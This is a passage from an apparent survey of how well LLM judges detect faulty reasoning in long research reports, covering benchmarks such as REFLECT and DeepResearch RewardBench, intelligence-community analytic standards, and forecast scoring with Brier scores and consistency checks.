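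How often a judge would succeed by guessing depends on how often it produces ties:

- A judge that gives every text an 8 never succeeds.
- A judge that picks 7, 8 or 9 at random ties a third of the time and succeeds a third of the time.
- A judge that picks any whole number from 1 to 10 at random succeeds 45% of the time.

Guessing can therefore approach a 50% success rate but not exceed it. A rate well above 50% shows that a judge noticed at least some faults, while a lower rate is harder to interpret. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 pairs that tested reasoning in research records. It is very unlikely to have preferred the faulty version every time, so it probably gave most pairs identical marks.

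### Whole reports and single passages

The table shows how often seven of the 14 judges succeeded when they scored whole reports with a rubric.

| Judge | All 200 pairs | Relevance (58) | Evidence and facts (83) | Expression (30) | Incoherence (29) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% | 39.7% | 51.8% | 43.3% | 55.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46.5% | 43.1% | 43.4% | 43.3% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.5% | 34.5% | 44.6% | 43.3% | 58.6% |
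| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 39.7% | 33.7% | 36.7% | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0% | 29.3% | 37.3% | 26.7% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% | 41.4% | 30.1% | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 3.4% | 6.0% | 3.3% | 3.4% |

The best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded on 95 of the 200 pairs and the runner-up on 93, so their order means little. On the other 105 pairs, GPT-5.3-Codex either gave a tie or preferred the faulty report. Both count as failures in the success rate, although they are very different outcomes for anyone who uses the scores. The best results on research records were similar, at 45.7% for faults in reasoning and 54.5% for faults in the use of search tools.

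Most of the stronger judges did best on incoherence. This is mildly encouraging, but the result comes from only 29 pairs, and the category mixes broken inferences with bad organization.

Judges did better when they scored a single passage instead of the whole report:

| Judge | Whole report, no rubric | Passage, no rubric | Whole report, rubric | Passage, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 23.2% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
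| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 34.8% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 37.6% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 25.4% | 14.5% | 34.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 32.5% to 56.9% when it applied the rubric to passages. A fault that barely affects the impression of a long report stands out in a paragraph. The rubric also helped, but part of its benefit may come from reducing ties. An average of several marks can take more values than a single mark, so ties are rarer and even random variation yields more successes. This can't explain all of the improvement, since the two best results are above 50%.

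The passage test also makes the judge's task easier by directing it to the edited passage. In ordinary use, nobody knows which passage is faulty, so the judge would have to score all of them, and small random differences between the scores could hide the faulty one.

Some faults are also easier to see in the whole report. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at noticing that a report had drifted off topic when they read all of it. In the bus report, a judge that read only the first paragraph could notice that nothing connects the four facts to 24,000 sales, but it couldn't notice the contradiction, because the 15% limit on growth comes in a later paragraph.

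Many developers use judges to pick the best of several reports. Judges succeeded even less often when the original had to outscore four to seven altered versions at once, though the drop was smaller for reports than for research records.

### Weakened arguments and longer reports

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 300 instances from ReportLogic, but their judges compared the original and altered reports directly. In one test, the altered report was weaker on a single dimension, such as warrants or internal consistency. The judge had to prefer the original on that dimension, and a tie counted as a failure. In the other test, the altered report made the same argument but was longer, had more signposting or used more evidence-related language. Here the judge failed only if it preferred the altered report. Two annotators screened the altered reports to make sure each change was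 noticeable, realistic and limited to its target.

DeepSeek-V3 failed to penalize weakened arguments most often, on nearly every dimension. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max did much better.

When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 penalized a damaged report, it confined its criticism to the damaged dimension more precisely than any other judge. But it often accepted reports with missing warrants or weak links between sentences. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reason fills in missing steps to make sense of what it reads. Given the bus report, such a judge might infer that more charging stations let buses run longer routes, so operators will replace more diesel buses. That warrant is plausible, but it isn't in the report. Filling in steps is useful for most reading tasks, but here the judge has to assess whether the report itself gives the reason.

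This is only a suggested explanation. Making the judge quote the sentence that contains the warrant could test it. If o3 then caught more of the damaged reports, it had probably been supplying the missing warrants itself.

Qwen3-Max had the opposite pattern. It usually preferred the undamaged report, but it marked the damaged one down on several dimensions at once. Its overall verdicts may be useful even though its separate marks for evidence, warrants and consistency mostly reflect one general impression.

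In the second test, extra length misled the judges most consistently. Adding structure and labeling existing statements as evidence also had some effect, and more cautious wording had the least.

Most of the changes had little effect on LogicJudge's verdicts, but it still favored longer reports. When two arguments are equivalent, a judge has few differences to base a choice on. The longer version repeats its claims and reasons, which can make the links between them seem easier to follow. LogicJudge's training may also contribute, because it included few close comparisons from which to learn when to declare a tie. A model that writes longer reports could therefore rank higher on ReportLogic's leaderboard without arguing any better.

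LogicJudge also missed many faults in local coherence. In these faults, a condition or definition often shifts slightly from one sentence to the next, so no single sentence is wrong. LogicJudge's training examples included brief, general reasons for each verdict and didn't necessarily identify the sentences that clashed.

Long reports can mislead judges even when no one has altered them. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about simulating an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. One report of about 12,000 tokens covered the simulation software in detail but spent only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation, which was the actual problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while human experts gave it 5.87.

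### DeepResearch RewardBench: agreement with earlier scores

*DeepResearch RewardBench*, from November 2026, reduces the effect of length by comparing only reports whose lengths are within 10% of each other. Its 866 reports, on tasks from DeepResearch Bench and ResearcherBench, form 160 pairs, 138 groups of three and 33 groups of four. Nineteen models had to pick the best report in each group and rank all the reports in groups of three or four. The table shows three of the models. Llama-RM is a reward model, which outputs a score instead of a written judgment.

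| Judge | Best of 2 | Best of 3 | Full ranking of 3 | Best of 4 | Full ranking of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 60.1% | 47.1% | 57.6% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 91.3% | 70.3% | 81.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama-RM (70B) | 66.3% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 72.7% | 48.5% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% | 17% | 25% | 4% |

These rates can't be compared directly with the far lower ones in REFLECT, because the two benchmarks define a correct answer differently. In REFLECT, the better report is the one without the added fault. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, it is the one that scored higher under the original benchmark's method, with Gemini 2.5 Pro applying RACE or o3-mini applying an expert rubric. Evaluators who held or were pursuing doctorates then removed the sets on which they completely disagreed with those scores. A success rate of 91.9% therefore measures agreement with earlier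 LLM judges on cases that passed a human check. If RACE had scored the bus report above its rewrite and the pair had passed that check, a judge that detected the broken argument and preferred the rewrite would be marked wrong.

In one published error, for example, the question was about two ways of training small models, reinforcement learning and learning from a larger model's outputs. The rubric gave most weight to explaining why learning from a larger model's outputs works better. A report that explained this scored 0.556, and one that gave evidence for reinforcement learning instead scored 0.333. All three judges examined preferred the lower-scoring report. Their preference conflicts with the rubric, but it doesn't show that they misjudged the reasoning.

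The researchers analyzed 52 judging errors by hand. In 63.5% of them, the judge had used criteria different from the rubric's. Only 7.7% involved a preference for length or visible structure, but the benchmark matches reports by length, so it can't show how common that preference is elsewhere.

Its most useful result for other benchmarks is that judges that compared reports directly were 25 to 28 percentage points more accurate than judges that scored each report separately. Separate scores clustered at 80 and 85 out of 100, so reports of different quality often tied, as they can in REFLECT. However, changing the order of the reports moved the results of direct comparison by up to 7 points.

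### Judging short arguments

Judges should do much better on short arguments if length is their main obstacle. In a May 2026 study, Ocampo and colleagues used 13,952 pairs drawn from 1,271 short debate arguments. Their best model, Llama-70B, had a kappa of 0.493, but that figure overstates its agreement with people.

For logic, Llama-70B gave the same answer as the crowdworker in 53.0% of cases. A program that always answered "the first argument is better" would have matched in 48.3%. Ocampo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.442 for that program, but the usual formula gives 0 for any rater that always gives the same answer, because its observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance. The published 0.493 can't be an ordinary kappa either.

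A rough correction is possible. People preferred the first argument in about 48% of cases and the second in about 40%, and the rest were ties. If Llama-70B used the three answers in the same proportions, chance agreement would be about 0.48² + 0.40² + 0.12² = 0.40, and kappa would be

(0.53 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.22

For logic, the model's ranking of the arguments had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking, compared with 0.15 for always choosing the first argument, so it wasn't merely guessing. But its agreement with people was almost identical for logic (53.0%), rhetoric (52.8%) and dialectic (how far an argument helps to settle a disagreement, 53.0%). The model may therefore have been judging general quality each time. Telling it to consider whether the premises were acceptable, relevant and sufficient didn't improve its answers.

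All 12 models are now old, so the results can't show how well a current judge would do, but they suggest that shortening the text isn't enough.

### Human preference as a yardstick

Many benchmarks validate their judge by asking people which of two reports they prefer. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined how well this method validates a judge. They used ScholarQA-CS2, which scores answers to computer science questions on relevance, coverage of the necessary points and two measures of citation quality.

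Five experts ranked reports by three systems on 200 questions, which gave 600 pairs of reports, each judged by two experts. The two experts reached the same verdict (a preference or a tie) on only 55.0% of pairs. The LLM judge's overall score matched the experts' verdicts in 51.6% of cases, rising to 62.4% on pairs where the experts agreed.

The judge agreed with the experts almost as often as the experts agreed with each other. This could equally mean that the judge works, as benchmark developers often conclude from such results, or that overall preference is too vague to test it. In a smaller part of the study, one expert's preferences depended mostly on relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on whether citations supported every claim.

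The judge's scores agreed more closely with the experts' preferences when averaged over many reports to rank systems than when used to rank individual reports. The correlations, measured with a version of Kendall's tau that handles ties, were 0.40 and 0.25. Hwang and colleagues conclude that human preference is suitable for comparing systems but not for validating a judge's scores on single reports or single qualities.

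Experts agree with the judge's score for a specific quality more often when they are asked to rate that quality. The overall preferences of experts in a related field matched the judge's coverage score for 25.0% of 60 pairs, while their ratings of coverage matched it for 58.3%. Agreement may also depend on expertise. The judge's overall score matched experts' preferences for 65.0% of pairs in the related-field group, compared with 57.3% of 75 pairs on questions that experts had written about their own specialties, but the samples are too small to establish whether expertise makes a difference.

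None of ScholarQA-CS2's four measures covers logic, but the same lesson should apply to judges of logic. To validate one, researchers need to ask experts about the argument itself, as Zhao and colleagues did for ReportLogic, because an overall preference doesn't show whether the argument affected the choice.

### Newer judges and finer protocols

One objection to these results is that the judges are out of date. The newest models in REFLECT are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and stronger ones have come out since. The Gemini judges also improved from version to version. On whole reports, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 4.5% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 24.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 32.5%.

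Other comparisons are less encouraging. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller and older GPT-5-mini on the same reports. Hwang and colleagues repeated their main analysis with six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and agreement with the experts ranged from 51.5% to 57.1%.

Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of long texts, including research reports, scientific surveys and fiction, averaging about 9,250 tokens. The 32 combinations of model and method averaged 56.4% accuracy, and the best reached 67.4%. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2 averaged 46.1%, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B reached 54.6% without its "thinking" mode. Turning that mode on lowered Qwen3-32B's average across methods from 57.6% to 52.5%. A model that is better at solving problems is therefore not necessarily a better judge. In RubricAtlas, the two judges rarely flagged the same missing inferential steps, even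 though one of them was a GPT-6 model.

The evidence for finer protocols is stronger. In REFLECT, combining passages with a rubric raised the success rate of every judge tested. In Chen and colleagues' test, rubrics raised average accuracy on DeepResearch Bench reports from 54.8% to 70.8%. But they raised it only from 41.8% to 47.9% on a newer set of research reports in English and Chinese, and they lowered it on medical reviews. How much rubrics help depends on how well their criteria fit the task.

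Judges also do better when they can see the source material. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges checked statements with or without the sources. They were scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on good and bad cases, so guessing gives 0.5. The best judge without the sources scored 0.587, while the worst judge with them scored 0.775. Access to sources should help a great deal with wrong citations and invented facts, but it would help less with the bus report, whose four facts already match their sources.

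Automated peer review offers a closer parallel to judging an argument. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, introduced errors into the research logic of nearly 150 full papers. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 of these altered papers to test a specialized reviewing system. A reviewer succeeded only if it listed the error among the paper's weaknesses. ProReviewer, which runs on a model with 8 billion parameters, found 27% of the errors. The best general method, running on a model almost 50 times larger, found 21%. A better procedure can thus make up for a much smaller model, but both methods missed most of the errors. For errors in a paper's conclusion, both found 27%.

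A judge may find a fault and still not lower the score. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes an automated auditor that flagged a planted fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases but didn't reduce the relevant mark as far as its rubric required. In 17 of 23 research packages, it also rounded the overall average up just enough for acceptance. REFLECT uses only scores, so it may underestimate how many faults its judges detect.

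The paper proposes having the model list the faults and a fixed formula calculate the verdict. For the bus report, the judge would record that a 15% limit on growth rules out 24,000 sales, and a program would then apply the penalty for a contradiction in the main conclusion. Good marks for style could no longer reduce that penalty. But the formula can only count faults that the judge finds, and to find this one, the judge has to read both paragraphs and do the arithmetic.

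## Intelligence analysis and forecasting: graded reasoning and known outcomes

US intelligence agencies were grading the reasoning in analytical reports long before AI wrote any. In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the failed assessment of Iraq's weapons, Congress ordered them to adopt standards for argument. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set those standards in 2007 in Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI last approved them in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*.

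### What Directive 203 requires

The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains nine "tradecraft standards" that reviewers use to evaluate finished reports. Four of them concern the argument. The last column applies them to the bus report.

| Standard | What analysts must do | Bus report |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Support each judgment with relevant information and "coherent reasoning", stay consistent, and acknowledge important contrary information | Nothing connects the four facts to 24,000 sales, and the 15% limit contradicts the forecast. |
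| Assumptions | Separate information from assumptions and judgments, state any assumption the argument hinges on, and explain what follows if it is wrong | It never states that growth would have to rise to 26% a year. |
| Uncertainty | State how likely the outcome is, how confident they are in the basis for that judgment, and why | It says only that sales "will" reach 24,000. |
| Alternatives | Identify and assess other plausible hypotheses, especially in forecasts | It doesn't consider 20,700 or 18,250. |

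Analysts should also name indicators, which are developments that would change their judgment. Bus sales would have to reach about 15,100 in 2026 (12,000 × 1.26) to be on course for 24,000. If a report gave this figure, readers could test the forecast two years early.

For likelihood, analysts must use one of two fixed sets of terms. This is the more common set:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
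| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

A sentence must not combine a likelihood with a level of confidence, because likelihood is about the event and confidence is about the basis for the judgment. For example, someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50%.

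Another standard is that analysts should make the most accurate judgments they can and not avoid difficult ones to reduce the risk of being wrong. Without such a rule, a report could do well on logic by concluding almost nothing.

### How reliably people apply the standards

*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether different people give the same report the same grade. Its 15 raters had experience marking essays and held or were pursuing research degrees in the humanities. After two hours of training, they graded 64 reports over four days with a slightly adapted version of ODNI's scoring guide. The reports answered four invented intelligence problems, each with all the information needed to solve it. Raters scored each report on eight of the nine standards, most of them from 0 to 3, and added up the scores.

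The intraclass correlation measures how far differences in the scores reflect the reports and not the raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Number of raters whose scores are averaged | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.608 |
| 15 | 0.897 |

By the usual conventions, the reliability value is poor for one rater and good for three. Marcoci and colleagues therefore recommend at least three raters per report. ReportLogic's annotators reached a kappa of 0.71, but they only had to compare two reports at a time, and kappa isn't equivalent to the measure Marcoci and colleagues used.

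Averages are more reliable because individual quirks partly cancel out. If r is the reliability of one rater, a standard formula for the average of k raters is

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.366 and k = 15, this gives 0.90, close to the measured value. So a group's average can be highly reproducible even when its members often disagree, though averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the raters share.

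The choice of criteria mattered about as much as the number of raters. Dropping the standard on charts and other visuals raised the figure for three raters from 0.608 to 0.759, while doubling the number of raters to six raised it to 0.768.

Raters complained of "box-ticking" because the guide gave marks for the presence of a feature even when it was done badly. One said it "rewarded just putting headings and separating information." Under the accuracy criterion, an unclear judgment scored 0, a conditioned one 1 and an unconditioned one 2, whether or not the judgment was right. The bus report's unconditioned forecast of 24,000 would probably get 2, and the rewrite, which begins "If growth stays near the 20% of 2025", would get 1.

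Marcoci and colleagues leave open whether a high grade means good reasoning or a correct conclusion. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) are more critical, arguing in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that agencies adopted their norms on the authority of prominent insiders without testing them systematically, and that some current practices may make analysis worse.

### Scoring a forecast with the Brier score

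One way to test such norms is to wait and see whether the forecasts come true. None of the report benchmarks described so far does this. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose a report gives a 70% chance that bus sales will reach 20,000 in 2028. If they do, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if they don't, it is 0.7² = 0.49. The score for several forecasts is the average of their individual scores. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time.

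The bus report gives no probability. If "will" means 100%, its forecast of at least 24,000 sales scores either 0 or 1.

A good score doesn't always require good reasoning. As *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out, a constant forecast can do well when most questions have the same answer. If only 10% of events happen, a forecaster who says 10% every time averages 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 without studying a single question. A formula from 1973, the Murphy decomposition, exposes this by splitting the average score:

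Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so 0 is best. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate more likely events from less likely ones. Uncertainty depends only on how evenly the outcomes are split. The constant forecaster has 0 reliability, 0 resolution and 0.09 uncertainty, so its score is 0 − 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. Good analysis should raise resolution.

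Intelligence reports can be scored this way if their wording is precise enough. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2018) examined 3,622 forecasts from such reports, 2,013 of which had verbal probabilities that could be converted into numbers. These forecasts matched the outcomes well, although they were underconfident. This result doesn't show whether the better-argued reports were more accurate.

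### Which written reasons go with accuracy

Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence on that question, because many participants explain their forecasts in short written rationales. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to look for two habits of reasoning in these rationales.

One was the use of comparison classes, or sets of similar past cases. Forecasters were asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019. One speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, a starting point for estimating how often such launches happen.

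The other habit was dialectical complexity, or weighing competing views against each other. Its counterpart, elaborative complexity, means giving many reasons for the same view.

| Feature of a forecaster's rationales | Correlation with accuracy, 485 paid online workers | Correlation with accuracy, 1,948 yearly records from a larger tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |

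In both groups, these features predicted accuracy better than rationale length did. But the software counted words and phrases, so it didn't measure whether a forecaster who wrote "however" had taken the objection seriously.

Language models make it possible to grade the content more directly. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to look for 60 patterns of reasoning in 55,463 rationales that people wrote between 2011 and 2015. GPT-4o scored each pattern 0, 1 or 2, and a statistical model combined the scores into one grade.

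The grade correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season. The second figure is higher because luck partly averages out over many questions. Extreme confidence and confirmation bias were among the patterns that lowered the grade for single forecasts the most. A match between the forecast and its rationale raised it the most, which is encouraging for anyone grading whether conclusions follow from reasons.

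The grade was more useful for identifying weak forecasts than for separating good ones from excellent ones. A low grade is therefore a useful warning about a forecast, but a high grade is weaker evidence that it is right.

Human ratings of 5,190 of these rationales correlated only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4o's grade. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-4o saw the probability that went with each rationale, while the human raters didn't and so couldn't check whether the rationale matched it. The raters also favored long rationales, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy.

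GPT-4o might also have known how events from 2011 to 2015 turned out. Karvetski and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the test on questions that resolved in 2025, after the model's training data ended. The correlation for single forecasts was still 0.16. Human ratings did slightly better this time, at 0.19, so GPT-4o's advantage over human readers depends on the setting.

The grade isn't a pure measure of logic either. The statistical model's weights were fitted to predict accuracy, and the 60 patterns include the use of news sources and attention to deadlines. The original rationales were also short, averaging 60 words.

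### Consistency checks and sure losses

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts without waiting for the outcome. The researchers asked AI models related questions separately and checked whether the probabilities were consistent with each other.

Suppose a model gives a 0.6 chance that bus sales will reach 20,000 in 2028 and, when asked separately, a 0.5 chance that they won't. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1.

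A forecaster who bets according to these probabilities can be made to lose money because of this error. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if sales reach 20,000 and another pays $1 if they don't. A forecaster who believes both probabilities should accept $0.60 and $0.50 as fair prices. If a trader sells the forecaster both tickets for $1.10, exactly one of them will pay $1, so the forecaster is certain to lose $0.10.

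Paleka and colleagues use a slightly different price, based on a market whose payments depend on logarithms. If a is the probability of an event and b is the probability of its negation, the violation is

V = −2 × ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

For a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, V is −2 × ln(√0.30 + √0.20) = −2 × ln(0.995), or about 0.01. If b were 0.4, V would be 0. Because of the logarithms, an error of the same size produces a larger violation when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but their violation is about 0.057.

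The study used ten checks. The table shows how strongly four of them, and the total, correlated with Brier scores. A positive figure means that less consistent models also made worse forecasts.

| Check | Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Either event | P(A or B) is at least as high as P(A) and P(B), and no higher than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
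| Both events | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than their sum minus 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did best. Suppose a model forecasting bus sales gives a 50% chance that battery prices will fall again, and a 60% chance of 24,000 sales if they do. The chance of both is 30%, so the overall chance of 24,000 sales can't be lower than that. To get this right, a forecaster has to understand how the two events are connected, which may be why the check is informative.

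These correlations come from only eight models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and they may arise only because stronger models are better at both tasks. Making a model more consistent didn't reliably improve its accuracy. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation check perfectly, so consistency is a minimum requirement. Its main advantage is speed, because it can be checked before the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which anyone can use to score a model today.

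The same idea applies to a contradiction within one report. If the bus report presents both 24,000 sales and growth of no more than 15% a year as certain, a trader could charge a reader who believes it $1 for a ticket on each claim. Each ticket pays $1 if its claim is true. At most one can pay, so the reader would lose at least $1. But a report with no contradictions could pass every such test without giving any reason for its forecast.

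*Martingale Score* (2025) tests how a model's estimates change as it reasons. If a forecaster can tell that further thought will raise its estimate, it should raise the estimate now. Predictable changes therefore suggest that the model is reinforcing its first estimate instead of weighing evidence.

### Grades for AI forecasts compared with outcomes

Two recent benchmarks grade both the reasoning and the accuracy of AI forecasts. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), an LLM judge graded rationales from 1 to 5 on their sources, use of evidence, synthesis, uncertainty, and how well the reasoning matched the forecast. On 170 forecasts, the judge's scores differed from human scores by less than half a point on average.

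The five models differed most on synthesis, where GPT-5 averaged 4.14, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.19 and Llama 4 Scout 2.29. Yang and colleagues connect GPT-5's lead in reasoning with its better forecasts. But they compare averages for five models, which also differ in knowledge and general ability. This comparison doesn't show whether a model's well-reasoned forecasts come true more often than its badly reasoned ones.

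*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) compares individual forecasts by AI agents. The agents answer questions about past events but can search only for material from before a chosen date. Some also draw a graph of the causes they expect to matter. Another AI system then builds a graph of what led to the outcome. The reasoning score is the share of the five most important events in this second graph that the agent had included in its own.

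| | Correct forecasts (338) | Wrong forecasts (187) |
|---|---|---|
| Important events included | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| Cited sources that also appear in the later evidence | 62.6% | 48.0% |

Correct forecasts had somewhat better support, but the difference in reasoning was small. Drawing a graph didn't make the agents more accurate either, as they were right 64.4% of the time with a graph and 68.8% with search alone. Chi and colleagues suggest that the agents find relevant causes but struggle to turn them into a probability, which is again the step from evidence to conclusion.

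Their reasoning score doesn't test that step. It counts events, as a coverage score does, so an agent could list all five and still draw the wrong conclusion. The reference graphs also have faults, and human reviewers accepted only 68% of the 492 events they checked.

So neither benchmark shows whether AI forecasts that follow from their stated evidence are more accurate than those that don't. No published study appears to grade the logic of full AI-written reports and compare the grades with outcomes. The closest is Karvetski and colleagues' (2026) work on short rationales written by people.

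### Why one outcome proves little

A sound argument can end in a wrong forecast because evidence about the future only makes an outcome likely. If a report correctly concludes that an event has a 70% chance, events like it will still fail to happen about three times in ten. A valid inference from a false premise can also reach a false conclusion. If a newspaper printed the wrong sales figures, a careful calculation from them will be wrong too.

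A poor argument can also lead to a correct forecast by luck. If a new subsidy in 2027 pushed bus sales to 24,000, grading the bus report only by the outcome would give it a good grade despite the missing step in its argument.

Luck averages out over many questions, and a simple calculation shows how many. Suppose the true chance of each event is 70%. A report that says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one that says 50% always scores 0.25. The better report leads by 0.04 on average, but it loses on 30% of the questions. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.18. To have an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs

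n = (2.8 × standard deviation / average lead)²

independent questions, where 2.8 is the factor for those two percentages.

| Weaker report's forecast | Average lead of the better report | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | about 165 |
| 60% | 0.01 | about 660 |
| 65% | 0.0025 | about 2,600 |

Halving the gap between the forecasts quadruples the number of questions needed. Even if all 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench were forecasts, they would be too few for any row of this table.

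Detecting a link between grades and accuracy takes similar numbers of forecasts. For a correlation r, the same standard requires about 7.84 / r² forecasts, which is roughly 220 for the 0.19 that Karvetski and colleagues (2026) found for GPT-4o's grades and 1,600 for the 0.07 they found for human ratings. The questions also have to be independent. Forecasts of bus sales in 50 countries would provide much less information than 50 unrelated forecasts, because a change in battery prices would affect sales in all of them.

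Human forecasters have trouble answering many questions while analyzing each one in depth. The essay *the rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* notes that nearly all tournaments have at least 30 questions, which makes it hard to spend ten hours on each. AI systems can write hundreds of long reports quickly, so they are limited mainly by the wait for outcomes.

Using past events avoids the wait for outcomes, but those outcomes may already be in a model's training data. Without search, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of the questions in *WorldReasoner* correctly. Its accuracy fell to 52.7% when Chi and colleagues excluded questions that had opened before its training data ended. A test of reasoning would also have to exclude such questions and still have several hundred left.
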